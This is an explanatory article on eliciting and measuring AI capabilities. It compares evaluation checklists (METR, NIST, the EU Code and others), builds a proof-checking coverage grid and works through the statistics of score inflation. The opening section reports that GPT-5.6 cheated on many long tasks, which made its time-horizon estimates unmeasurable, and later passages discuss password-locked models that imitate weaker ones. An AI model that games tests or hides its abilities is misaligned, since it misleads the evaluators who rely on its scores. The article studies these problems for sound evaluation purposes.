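| Count it as failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and the highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the runs left METR without data on several long tasks that would have been especially informative.

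In a made-up example, a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, succeeding honestly in two, failing honestly in three and cheating in five. An evaluator who counts cheating as failure reports a success rate of 20% and assumes that the model could not have solved any of the five honestly. One who counts cheating as success reports 70% and assumes that it could have solved them all. One who discards those runs reports 40% and assumes that the model would have done as well on those five as on the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mostly on tasks it finds hard.

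METR's three kinds of failure don't determine which rule is right, because cheating can resemble more than one of them. It resembles a spurious failure if the model could have solved the task honestly, since a habit kept it from using an ability it had, and a real failure if the model cheated because it couldn't find an honest solution. Evaluators may be able to tell from a transcript that the model cheated, but not what it would have done otherwise.

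The evaluator can close the loophole and run the task again. METR also believes that a scaffold's prompts and a task's exact wording can affect how often a model cheats, so pressing a model for the highest possible score may encourage cheating. That would be a particular problem for elicitation, since most advice about prompts is meant to raise scores.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, relying on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, but METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

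### Keeping the final test separate

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science deals with cheating more directly in its July 2026 document. It recommends cutting off internet access when a task doesn't need it, isolating the test environment carefully and using language models to search transcripts for shortcuts. These measures can prevent or detect cheating, but they don't determine how to score it.

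The Network brings together nine countries and the European Union, and wrote the document for outside evaluators who use existing benchmarks. It covers multiple-choice and open-ended tests with automatic marking. The exclusions are extensive:

- Building new tests and interpreting the results
- Attempts to break a model's safeguards
- Tests of agents, including tool use and long tasks
- Assessment by experts of professional-level work
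- Tests of how a model is inclined to behave, as opposed to what it can do
- Studies of how much a model helps people, and the newer "open-world" evaluations

Many of its practices would also suit agents, as the Network points out. But excluding agents also leaves out scaffolds and tools, which produced some of the largest gains in earlier tests.

The Network's central rule is to tune the elicitation on one set of questions and report the score on another. It calls breaking this rule one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, because the best of many attempts usually looks better than it is. Following a protocol from the AI Security Institute, it recommends dividing the questions into three sets with no overlap:

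| Set | Suggested size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | A few questions, such as 2 to 5 | Trying things by hand and reading the answers |
| Tuning | 70–80% of the questions | Comparing prompts, settings and other choices |
| Evaluation | 20–30% of the questions | The final reported score |

The percentages are a rule of thumb, and with a very large benchmark the tuning set could be a smaller share. Small benchmarks are harder to divide. An evaluator might split GPQA Diamond's 198 questions into 3 for exploration, 150 for tuning and 45 for the final score. If a model gets about half of the 45 right, the standard error is about 7.5 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for the full set. The 95% confidence interval extends nearly 15 points in each direction, a margin larger than many of the improvements elicitation produces.

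The Network also recommends comparing results on the exploratory set with the developer's published scores to check that the model is working normally. A provider may serve a model with a faulty template or with coarser weights to save money. But the set's five questions can reveal only a severe fault. A model that should score 80% will get exactly four of the five right 41% of the time, and a damaged copy that scores 60% will do so 26% of the time. The tuning set would be much better for this comparison.

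Much of this advice builds on NIST AI 800-2, which calls elicitation "performance optimisation". The name avoids implying that the ability was already in the model, which is sensible when the improvement comes from a calculator or an elaborate scaffold. However, it makes it less clear that a low score may come from a poor test.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the release of AI 800-2 as a draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. AI 800-2 sets out voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. It still appears to be a draft. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the NIST centre responsible for it has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November the centre issued a separate draft, announced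 in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments open until 22 February. The Network's document excludes uplift, which is the help a system gives people beyond what they could already do.

Agreement between the NIST and Network documents is weak evidence that the practices work, because the two sets of recommendations were not developed independently. NIST (2026) reports that its centre hosted Network members in San Diego in December 2025, and that the preliminary consensus reflected many of the centre's own efforts.

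### What to write down

The Network distinguishes between how a model produces its answers and how an evaluator marks them. Evaluators should always mark every model in a comparison the same way. They can vary prompts and settings between models to find out what each one can do, since a prompt that suits one model may work badly on another, but should keep them fixed when comparing the effect of a particular prompt.

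Allowing prompts and settings to vary makes good records more important. The Network recommends recording these choices in particular:

| Choice | How it can affect a result |
|---|---|
| Sampling settings, such as temperature | They control how random the answers are, though answers can vary even at a temperature of zero |
| Reasoning effort | More effort usually helps, at greater cost, and the benefit depends on the subject |
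| Provider and serving configuration | The same model may have a shorter context or coarser weights |
| Safeguards | Refusals can hide an ability, so the evaluator records any attempt to bypass them |
| Number of attempts and how they are combined | The choice changes what the score measures |

Evaluators should also keep full logs and record the versions of the model and test code. They should note each change they make during tuning, the reason for it, and what happened to the score. The Network wants these records to include discarded settings, which would let readers see how many prompts were tried before the final one.

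GUIDE-LLM, a checklist for behavioural and social scientists, has no such requirement. It appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in June 2026, in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026). Its 14 items are:

| Part | Items |
|---|---|
| Use | What the model was for; how far the process was automated |
| Model | Exact version and date of access; type of access and whether calls were separate; settings and number of runs; customisation; memory between sessions |
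| Prompts | Exact prompts; system-wide instructions |
| Data | Handling of personal or sensitive data |
| Validation | Human checks of the output; later processing, such as filtering answers in the wrong format |
| Reproducibility | Shared code |
| Interests | Funding, free access to models and other ties |

These items would prevent much confusion. "ChatGPT" can refer to several models, and the same model can behave differently on a website than through an API because the hidden instructions differ. If all 14 items were filled in, a reader comparing the multiplication scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 would at least see that the prompts and settings were different.

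A researcher could still try 200 prompts, report the best one word for word and complete every item truthfully. Feuerriegel and colleagues chose the items by consensus. A panel of 68 experts rated a first list, and a panel of 80 then voted on each revised item. An item needed more than two-thirds of the votes to pass. Items on the reason for the prompt design, comparison with other models, and the risk that the model had seen the test materials in training all fell short. These three are among eight optional items in the online version, but none of the eight covers the number of prompts tried.

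This omission makes sense for some of the intended audience. A psychologist who uses a model to label 10,000 social media posts needs to show that the labels agree with human judgment, and may not care how well another prompt would have done. But the checklist also covers studies of the models themselves. If such a study reports that a model lacks an ability, readers can't tell from the 14 items how hard the researchers looked for it.

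### How much elicitation is enough

The AI Security Institute pays more attention to the search itself. It groups its checklist under scientific rigour, sharing knowledge within the organisation and "elicitation craftsmanship". Rigour includes setting a proper baseline, choosing the type of analysis, running a pilot study and preventing test data from leaking into development. The Institute's researchers share what they learn in a common reporting format and include negative results, so colleagues don't repeat failed experiments.

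Craftsmanship covers the quality of the attempts. Researchers should find and fix obvious failures, give the model suitable tools and try every prompting technique that could help. The Institute's examples of elicitation include prompts, tools, agent scaffolds, choosing the best of several answers, and using groups of models that criticise one another's work.

Exhausting the techniques is a demanding standard if taken literally. The 58 techniques in the Prompt Report form 1,653 pairs, even without varying the wording or examples. An evaluator has to judge which are worth testing, and the Institute accepts that parts of this work are a craft. It treats the more intuitive advice as evolving norms and has set up a working group to coordinate it.

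Evaluators can decide how much elicitation is enough by considering who might use the model. The Institute points out that malicious users differ in elicitation skill, subject knowledge and the computing power they can afford. A lone amateur may know a few prompting tricks, whereas a well-funded group could build a scaffold with many copies of a model.

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a commitment. The chapter applies to developers of models that may pose systemic risks, such as helping with large cyberattacks. Appendix 3 commits signatories to elicitation that is at least state of the art and minimises the risks of under-elicitation and of deception by the model. Its examples of what to adapt or use are test-time compute, rate limits, scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and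 prompts.

At a minimum, signatories' elicitation must match what relevant malicious users could achieve and how the model is expected to be used, including the scaffolds and tools it will have in products. A test with a bare chat interface would fall short if the developer planned to sell the model as a coding agent. Both standards would be hard to meet with only the methods in the Network's document, which mostly concern prompts and settings.

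The Code also deals with the resources that good elicitation needs:

- Access, where appropriate, to internal signals, token probabilities and chains of thought, and to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards
- Enough time, with at least 20 business days given as suitable for most risks and methods
- Enough computing power for long, parallel and repeated runs
- Engineering support to find and fix bugs or refusals that lower the score artificially

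The last of these closely matches METR's spurious failures. Qualified outside evaluators should get adequate access, information, time and resources. Developers must normally involve such evaluators unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or they can't find anyone suitable. The appendix does not apply to the lighter checks that developers run during model development.

A "state of the art" standard has the advantage of rising as methods improve, but compliance is hard to judge because the appendix doesn't list methods that would meet it. A cyber test limited to one million tokens might have been acceptable in 2024, but the AI Security Institute's 50-million-token runs suggest that it could now miss much of what a capable attacker would get from the model.

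Outsiders also depend heavily on what developers disclose. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared reports from eight developers with the Code's provisions on elicitation. The evidence for Claude Sonnet 4.5 included flexible token limits in cyber tests and, in some weapons tests, scoring that counted a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. A comparison like this can show that a company reported a method, but it can't show whether a gap in a report reflects poor elicitation or poor reporting.

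The Code is voluntary. Developers may show compliance with the EU's AI Act in other ways, and following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The European Commission's powers to enforce the rules for these models began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), so the Commission has had little time to show how strictly it will interpret "state of the art".

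### Conduct and range compared

On the conduct of an experiment, the five checklists compare as follows, with the AI Security Institute's taken from its public summary:

| | METR | AI Security Institute | International Network | EU Code | GUIDE-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tuning and final test | Two sets of tasks | Rules against leakage | Three sets of questions | General requirement of validity | Not covered |
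| Review of failures | Every test run below the best score | Glaring failures | Transcripts, especially of failed runs | Resources to find bugs and refusals | Not covered |
| Undeserved successes | Memorisation and bugs | Leakage only | Loopholes and contamination | General requirement of validity | Data leakage, as an optional item |
| Prompts and settings | Not itemised | Common reporting format | Detailed list | General requirement of reproducibility | Detailed list |
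| Unsuccessful attempts | Not itemised | Negative results | Discarded settings | Not itemised | Not covered |

NIST's draft overlaps with the Network's document, which refers readers to it for detail on settings, scoring and test code.

On the range of methods, they differ more:

| | METR | AI Security Institute | International Network | EU Code | GUIDE-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods named | Fine-tuning, tools, scaffolds, chain of thought | Prompts, tools, several answers, scaffolds, groups of models | Prompts and inference settings | Prompts, tools, scaffolds, fine-tuning, compute | None to try |
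| When to stop | Main failures addressed and no easy improvement known | Useful prompting techniques exhausted | Level suited to the purpose of the test | State of the art, matched to attackers and expected use | No rule |
| Access to probabilities or internal signals | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Where appropriate | Not covered |

GUIDE-LLM covers only reporting, and the Network's document mostly covers how to conduct evaluations. METR and the EU Code put more weight on finding better methods. METR's evaluator looks at what went wrong and tries to fix it, while a signatory to the Code starts from what an attacker or a customer could do with the model.

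Password-locked models illustrate a weakness in METR's approach. They imitate the mistakes of a weaker model, so the transcript of a failed run may look like ordinary ignorance. An evaluator would then classify the failure as real, try a few remedies and count it. METR suggested, but did not require, running its entire procedure on a password-locked model to see whether the lock changed the final score. The same exercise would be a good test of other elicitation checklists, since it would show whether people who follow them find more of a known ability than people who don't.

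None of the checklists includes an instruction to try a different response type when a model fails. The Code comes closest by providing for access to token probabilities, but it leaves their use to the evaluator. This omission hardly matters for most agent tasks, because the evaluator wants working software or a solved problem. It matters more for tests of knowledge and language. In Hu and Levy's grammar tasks, for example, an evaluator could follow any of these checklists carefully and still record only the model's answers to questions about the sentences.

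## Using a classification to find methods not yet tried

A coverage grid is a table that crosses stimulus types with response types and marks which combinations somebody has tried. If an evaluator had recorded only a model's answers to questions, the grid would make that easy to see. The hard part is choosing the headings. An unfinished taxonomy of AI evaluations from early 2024 has 24 dimensions, which range from the motive for an evaluation to its sensitivity to leaked test questions. Even with only two values per dimension, there would be about 16.8 million combinations, so any usable table has to leave out most combinations.

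### The dimensions that concern elicitation

Five of the 24 dimensions describe how an evaluator draws out an ability and records it:

| Dimension | What it describes | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | What the evaluator does to the prompt or the model | Prompting, fine-tuning, activation steering, choosing the best of several answers |
| Mode | The kind of result the evaluator is looking for | Worst case, best case, neutral case |
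| Pressure | How much effort goes into getting that result | Anything from one plain prompt to a long automated search |
| Data format and environment | What the model receives and where it can act | Questions, tasks, role-play or no prompt; text alone, tools, an isolated computer or the real world |
| Access | What the evaluator can observe | A description of the model, its outputs, some internal information, or everything |

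In worst-case mode, often called red teaming, evaluators look for the most harmful behaviour they can get from a model. In best-case mode they look for its highest performance, and in neutral mode they apply little or no pressure. The taxonomy adds two unusual modes. The future case is what people will get out of today's model with later methods. Nobody can run that test now, but researchers can study it with old models. In self-elicitation, a model tries to draw out its own abilities, as GPT-5.4-mini did when it wrote scaffolds for itself.

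Mode and pressure are easy to confuse. An evaluator who tries three prompts and reports the best score is using best-case mode with very low pressure. One who searches through 10,000 prompts is using the same mode with far more pressure. Readers therefore learn little from "We looked for the model's best performance" unless the evaluator also quantifies the effort.

There is no good unit for measuring elicitation pressure. Evaluators could count the compute spent on fine-tuning or on searching for prompts, but a prompt written by hand uses no compute and may work better than one found by a long search. Counting the bits of information supplied to the model works fairly well for fine-tuning but is awkward for scaffolds. A common unit would let evaluators correct for differences in pressure when comparing scores obtained in different ways. According to the taxonomy, no such unit exists, and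 it may be impossible to create one.

### Is there a list of stimulus and response types?

Recent schemes for documenting evaluations don't provide a classification for finding untried elicitation methods. *Eval Factsheets* (2025) sorts facts about an evaluation under context, scope, structure, method and alignment, and applies these headings to three benchmarks. It works well for describing a finished test, but nothing in it would lead an evaluator to try a different one. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) compares earlier frameworks and identifies seven that set out the stages or needs of an evaluation. Of these, only the UK AI Security Institute's protocol is specific to capability elicitation.

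*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests given to language models, comes closest to listing the choices involved in designing a test. It treats test format, source of the questions, prompting strategy, and output and scoring as separate choices. It describes three test formats. Structured tests have fixed questions and answer types, such as multiple choice, rating scales and short answers. Open-ended conversations let the model reply freely, and agentic simulations have it act in a scenario.

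The review also has a table that crosses these formats with eight subjects, such as values, morality, social interaction and language, and lists example studies. Three of the 24 cells have no example: attitudes in simulations, and the psychology of language in both conversations and simulations. But the review's chapter on language describes many studies of stories and other creative writing by models, which are hardly structured tests. So a cell can be empty because of how the studies were classified. The table also pairs formats with subjects, not with other methods, so it can't show whether anyone has, for example, read token probabilities after a role-play.

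Counts of existing benchmarks give a rough idea of which response types researchers neglect. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences:

| Response format | Benchmarks that use it | Benchmarks that use nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| Free response | 46.4% | 17.8% |
| Multiple choice | 40.0% | 18.5% |
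| Short free response | 38.5% | 13.2% |
| Other structured formats, such as JSON | 21.1% | 8.6% |

The reviewers recorded 422 benchmarks whose scores need only the model's outputs and 32 that need access to the model, for instance to its token probabilities. Some benchmarks count in both groups. The reviewers marked 79 benchmarks as using worked examples or something similar, and 214 as not using them. These figures cover papers up to 2024, and pairs of reviewers agreed only moderately well on a sample of 46 papers. Still, the gap between output-only benchmarks and those needing access is too large for reviewer disagreement to explain, and it shows that most of the field's effort has gone into what models write.

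### A coverage grid for finding an error in a proof

A coverage grid is easiest to build for one narrow ability. Finding the error in a mathematical proof is a good choice because it is harmless and there is a definite right answer. Here is a false theorem with a short proof:

*If 12 divides n², then 12 divides n.*

1. Suppose 12 divides n².
2. Then 3 divides n², and since 3 is prime, 3 divides n.
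3. Also, 4 divides n², so 4 divides n.
4. Since 3 and 4 have no common factor, 12 divides n.

The error is in line 3. If n is 6, then n² is 36, which is divisible by 4, but n is not. The line would be correct if it ended "so 2 divides n".

An evaluator could present a proof like this in six ways:

- Plain request: the proof and an instruction to find any error.
- Worked examples: the same, after several other proofs with their errors marked.
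- Pair: the faulty proof next to a corrected one.
- Unannounced error: a request to apply the theorem to a new problem, with the faulty proof supplied as background.
- Tools: the plain request and a program that can test numbers.
- Bare text: the proof with no request at all.

The evaluator can record five kinds of response. The model can explain the error in writing, choose a line, or rate its confidence in each line. The evaluator can also compare token probabilities, for example those of "so 4 divides n" and "so 2 divides n" at the end of line 3. Finally, the evaluator can use a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal signals to separate faulty lines from sound ones.

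The marks below are for a hypothetical evaluator who has been testing one model for a few weeks. They are not a survey of published work.

| | Written answer | Choice | Rating | Token probabilities | Internal signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | Tried | Tried | Untried | Untried | Untried |
| Worked examples | Tried | Tried | Untried | Untried | Untried |
| Pair | Untried | Tried | Untried | Untried | Untried |
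| Unannounced error | Untried | Meaningless | Meaningless | Untried | Untried |
| Tools | Tried | Untried | Untried | Meaningless | Meaningless |
| Bare text | Untried | Meaningless | Meaningless | Untried | Untried |

Six of the 30 cells are meaningless for this purpose. Nobody can ask the model which line is wrong without revealing that one may be, and bare text contains no question to answer with a choice or a rating. Once the model has run a program that prints a counterexample, its probabilities and internal signals mostly reflect the program's result. That leaves six cells tried and 18 untried.

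About half of the proofs should be sound, so that a model that rejects every proof doesn't appear to be good at finding errors. The proofs should also be new, because the model's training data probably contains hundreds of copies of the famous false proof that 1 equals 2.

### Choosing the next three cells

Eighteen untried cells are too many to fill at once, and some are hardly worth filling. Ratings took more compute and did not improve results in the comparison by Tsvilodub and colleagues, so that column can wait. Worked examples with token probabilities would probably behave much like its neighbours. The evaluator should prefer cells that are cheap, or that would catch a kind of failure the tried cells can't. Three stand out:

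| Cell | Cost | What it might reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare text, token probabilities | Two short readings per proof and no marking | A preference for valid steps in a model that misunderstands the request | Common wording can be more probable than correct wording |
| Unannounced error, written answer | One long answer per proof, and somebody to read it | Whether the model notices an error that nobody mentioned | A model that says nothing may have noticed and carried on |
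| Plain request, internal signals | The model's weights and several hundred labelled lines | Information about errors that never reaches the answer | The probe may learn to find errors by itself |

The first needs so few resources that the evaluator should run it even with low expectations, which should be lower for a large model than for a small one. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) compared string probabilities, forced choices and yes-or-no questions on sentences whose meaning depends on which word is emphasized. Prompting did badly with small models and improved as the models grew, which fits earlier work by Hu and Levy and by Hu and Frank. But on the larger Gemma 4 models, forced choice beat string probabilities by a wide margin. Presenting the two sentences side by side probably made it clearer what the question was about. The paper also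 casts doubt on the idea that any one method gives the true measure of a model's language ability, and compares string probabilities to producing language and prompts to understanding it.

The most productive column of the grid for a small model may be one of the weaker ones for its larger successor, so evaluators can't copy priorities from one model to the next.

The unannounced error takes the most work to mark of the three and is the least likely to raise the estimate of what the model can do. It is still worth testing because people who rely on a model to check their work usually don't know where the errors are, or that there are any. A low score in this cell and a high one for the plain request would mean that the model has the ability but does not use it unasked.

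Internal signals come last because a probe can find only what the evaluator has labelled. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) makes a related point in defending prompting against some researchers' view that it is inferior to studying a model's internals. Researchers found in-context learning (learning from examples in the prompt) through ordinary inputs and outputs. They found the reversal curse the same way, when models trained on "A is B" often couldn't answer questions that require "B is A". An evaluator looking only at the weights might have missed both unless they already knew what to look for.

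A cell marked "tried" may also be worth testing again. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave two personality questionnaires to 13 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. They crossed five personas with five equivalent versions of each of four parts of the prompt: the persona's wording, the task instruction, the questionnaire item and the symbols for the options. The full set of combinations is 3,125 prompts per item. They measured how far each change moved the distribution of answers.

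In most models, rewording the instruction or changing the option symbols changed the answers more than paraphrasing the persona or the item. For a substantial share of the items, these supposedly irrelevant changes accounted for more than half of the explained variation, and so for more than the choice of persona did. Personality questionnaires have no right answers, and these models were small, so the effect on proof-checking could be much smaller. It is still safer to write the amount of effort in each cell, such as "12 prompts, 100 proofs each", instead of a tick.

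### Finding new rows by asking models for lists

The six stimulus types came from one person's idea of how to test proof-checking. Anthropologists use free-listing to get beyond the researcher's own categories. They ask many people to name everything they can think of in a domain, such as illnesses or edible plants. Items that many people name, and name early, are the most salient.

*Reach Into The CHOIR* (Wigler and Tsfasman, 2026) adapted this to nine language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3.2. Wigler and Tsfasman took 100 open-ended questions from earlier research on how similar models' answers are. They asked each model for its top 25 responses to each question, ranked by confidence. A second version of the prompt also told the model to push beyond first instincts. With two prompts, three temperatures and five repetitions, each model could produce 30 lists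 per question, for a total of 270 across the nine models.

Software then grouped items that meant nearly the same thing into concepts and gave each concept a salience score:

S = (1 / N) × Σ (L − R + 1) / L

N is the number of lists, L is the length of a list and R is the concept's rank in it. The sum runs over the lists that contain the concept. If a concept appears in three of five lists of 25, at ranks 1, 5 and 25, those appearances add 1, 0.84 and 0.04 to the sum, so S is 1.88 / 5, or about 0.38.

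Models agreed with each other more than chance would predict on 93 of the 100 questions. But on 65 questions, more than half of the concepts from the second prompt had not appeared with the first. A second round of ordinary lists would also have produced some new concepts, so the added instruction doesn't account for all of them.

CHOIR measures which answers models give and how those answers differ, not what the models can do, so its use for a coverage grid is indirect. An evaluator could ask several models for 25 ways to find an error in a proof and look for ideas that come up more than once but rarely. Ideas such as "try to prove the opposite" and "apply each step to a small example" could become new stimuli. The evaluator would then have to test whether they help, since a model can recommend a method that doesn't improve its own performance.

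Two of the study's results suggest how to run such a search. A simple classifier identified the model behind a set of answers 87.7% of the time, even when the models had been given personas, but it was much worse at identifying the persona. So lists from several models should be more varied than lists from one model given several personas. When a question about how models describe themselves included a set of suggested terms, 78.3% of the resulting concepts closely matched the question's vocabulary, compared with 4.4% without those terms. So an evaluator who includes examples of proof-checking methods in the request will mostly get those same methods back.

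### Searching automatically for tasks

A program can also search for new stimuli and test them as it goes. Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation*, describe such a search in three steps:

1. The target model answers an existing set of questions, and the researchers write a short description of the domain.
2. A second model, the profiler, studies the target's right and wrong answers and its written reasoning. It guesses at a weakness and writes new questions to test the guess. Software keeps questions that the target gets wrong and that differ enough from one another.
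3. Another program groups the surviving questions and summarises each group as a task in plain English.

The search found hundreds of tasks on which models fail systematically, in areas such as law, forecasting and politeness. A comparable earlier method had found eight, some as broad as "complex counting". In one of the new tasks, o3-mini tended to accept a false claim after seeing it repeated. In another, Claude 3.5 Sonnet overestimated the connection between quantum computing and artificial general intelligence. These models are now far from the frontier, and newer ones may not have the same weaknesses.

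A run needs about a million input tokens and 10,000 output tokens for around 50 usable questions, or 20,000 input tokens per question. That is cheap compared with expert-written questions, which can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars each. The choice of profiler matters a good deal. On a forecasting test that measures how badly a model's probabilities contradict one another, GPT-4o's average inconsistency was 0.62 on questions found by DeepSeek-R1 and 0.33 on questions found by Llama 3.1 70B. Showing the profiler the target's reasoning led to harder legal questions, but generally not to harder questions about politeness or common misconceptions.

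The search keeps only questions that the target model fails, so the target will have got some of them wrong by chance. Brown and colleagues call their question sets small and noisy compared with standard benchmarks. But they found that weaker models usually also failed the questions aimed at a strong model, which chance alone would not explain.

This method searches for things a model can't do, but an evaluator could reverse the filter to elicit things it can. For the proof test, a profiler would take proofs the target had misjudged, rewrite the request, and keep the rewrites that led to a correct answer. That would quickly fill in the prompting rows of the grid, but it wouldn't explore the columns unless somebody also programmed the search to vary what it records.

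### What chat models may hide from ordinary questions

Bare text is the row evaluators are most likely to leave empty, because nearly all of them now test chat-trained models. One reason to fill it is that some abilities consist largely of bold guessing. Chat training teaches a model to answer as a helpful assistant and discourages bold guesses, because many of them are false. Users of GPT-4's base version have reported that it identified them from an unsigned draft and continued writing under their name. A chat model asked "Who wrote this?" may reply that it can't tell, even if it would assign the right name a high probability when continuing the text.

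The anecdotes are weak evidence. People remember the correct guess and forget the wrong ones, and a draft on an unusual subject may have only a few plausible authors. A proper test would use texts published after the model's training ended and compare the probability the model assigns to the true author's name with the probabilities it assigns to the names of similar writers, for both the base and chat versions.

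On METR's agent tasks, however, GPT-4's post-training revealed far more ability than it hid. The argument is best read as a claim about particular abilities, mostly inferring something from the style or origin of a text. Evaluators who care about such abilities need the base model, which developers of closed models rarely provide. They can easily ask a chat model to continue a document instead, but this may not undo the effects of post-training.

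The concern seems smaller for proof-checking. Developers reward chat models for correct mathematics, and pointing out an error is normal for an assistant. A model trained to be agreeable might still accept a user's faulty proof, which is another reason to test models on errors the prompt doesn't mention.

### The more methods, the luckier the winner

The more cells an evaluator tries, the more the best score tends to overstate the method's true accuracy. Suppose an evaluator tests 20 methods on 100 proofs each, and every method has a true accuracy of 50%. The scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score will average about 59%, 9 points above the true accuracy.

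The methods usually answer the same questions, so their errors are correlated: a hard proof tends to be hard however the evaluator asks about it. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the expected inflation is

inflation = σ × m × √(1 − ρ)

where σ is the standard deviation of one score and m is the expected maximum of that many standard normal draws. For 100 questions and a true accuracy of 50%, the inflation in percentage points is:

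| Methods tried | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 9.3 | 6.6 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 8.9 | 4.0 |

Twenty rewordings of one prompt will probably have highly correlated errors, so the highest score among them will be only slightly inflated. A coverage grid encourages evaluators to try dissimilar methods, which lowers the correlation and increases the inflation.

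A separate final test removes the bias, but with 100 new proofs its 95% margin of error would be about 10 points either way. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points between two methods that score near 50%, an evaluator needs about 1,570 proofs per method if each is tested on different proofs, or about 390 per method for a difference of 10 points. Testing both methods on the same proofs reduces these numbers when their errors are correlated.

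Few benchmark papers deal with any of this. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Score inflation from luck weakens claims that a method works much more than claims that a model lacks an ability. If the highest-scoring of 20 methods finds the error in only 3 out of 100 proofs, the true scores are probably even lower.

### Does a full grid show that an ability is missing?

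Suppose the evaluator tries a method from each of the 24 meaningful cells and the model fails every time. The simplest explanation is then that the model can't find errors in proofs, because each cell removes a different alternative explanation. Worked examples address confusion about the task, token probabilities address trouble stating an answer, and tools address slips in arithmetic. Twenty-four failures with rewordings of one prompt would be much weaker evidence that the ability is missing.

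Looking for empty cells in a classification can miss untried methods. A method nobody has thought of may have no cell. Worse, it may fall in a cell already marked as tried, as "Let's think step by step" would have in 2021.

Failed attempts to elicit an ability are weaker evidence that a model lacks it if the ability might respond only to methods outside the grid. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks the model is equally likely to have or lack the ability, and each dissimilar method has an independent 30% chance of revealing it if present. After ten failures, the probability that the model has the ability falls from 50% to 2.7%. But if there is a 10% chance that the ability, if present, responds only to methods outside the grid, the same ten failures leave a probability of 11%, and no number of further failures within the grid can bring it below 9%.

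Even if 20 randomly chosen methods all fail, up to 14% of all methods could still work, at 95% confidence, and an attacker needs only one. In practice the sample isn't random, because evaluators try methods they already know. It is also hard to say what share of a model's real use a grid covers, because users, some of them hostile, change what they ask as they learn what works.

A full grid can support the narrower statement that the methods tried, with the effort put into them, did not produce the ability. That is enough for many decisions. A company that wants to use a model to check proofs doesn't care about a method that nobody will discover for years. A government deciding whether to allow the release of a model's weights has more reason to care, because it can't recall the weights when someone discovers the method.

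Evaluators could strengthen the narrower statement with a forecast. They might record the best score reached after spending $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000, then estimate the score at $1 million, with a range of uncertainty. If scores were still rising, that would be a reason for caution even if all of them were low. The AI Security Institute also sees promise in using elicitation experiments to anticipate future models, because what takes elaborate methods today may roughly indicate where capabilities are heading. A sudden discovery would invalidate any such forecast, because earlier results would have given no sign of it.

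The 10% in the calculation above was made up, but researchers could estimate a real figure. They could take open models from 2023, fill in a grid for several abilities using only methods known then, and apply the methods of 2026 to every ability that seemed to be missing. The share of those abilities that the newer methods elicited would show how often a full grid's negative result proved wrong within three years.
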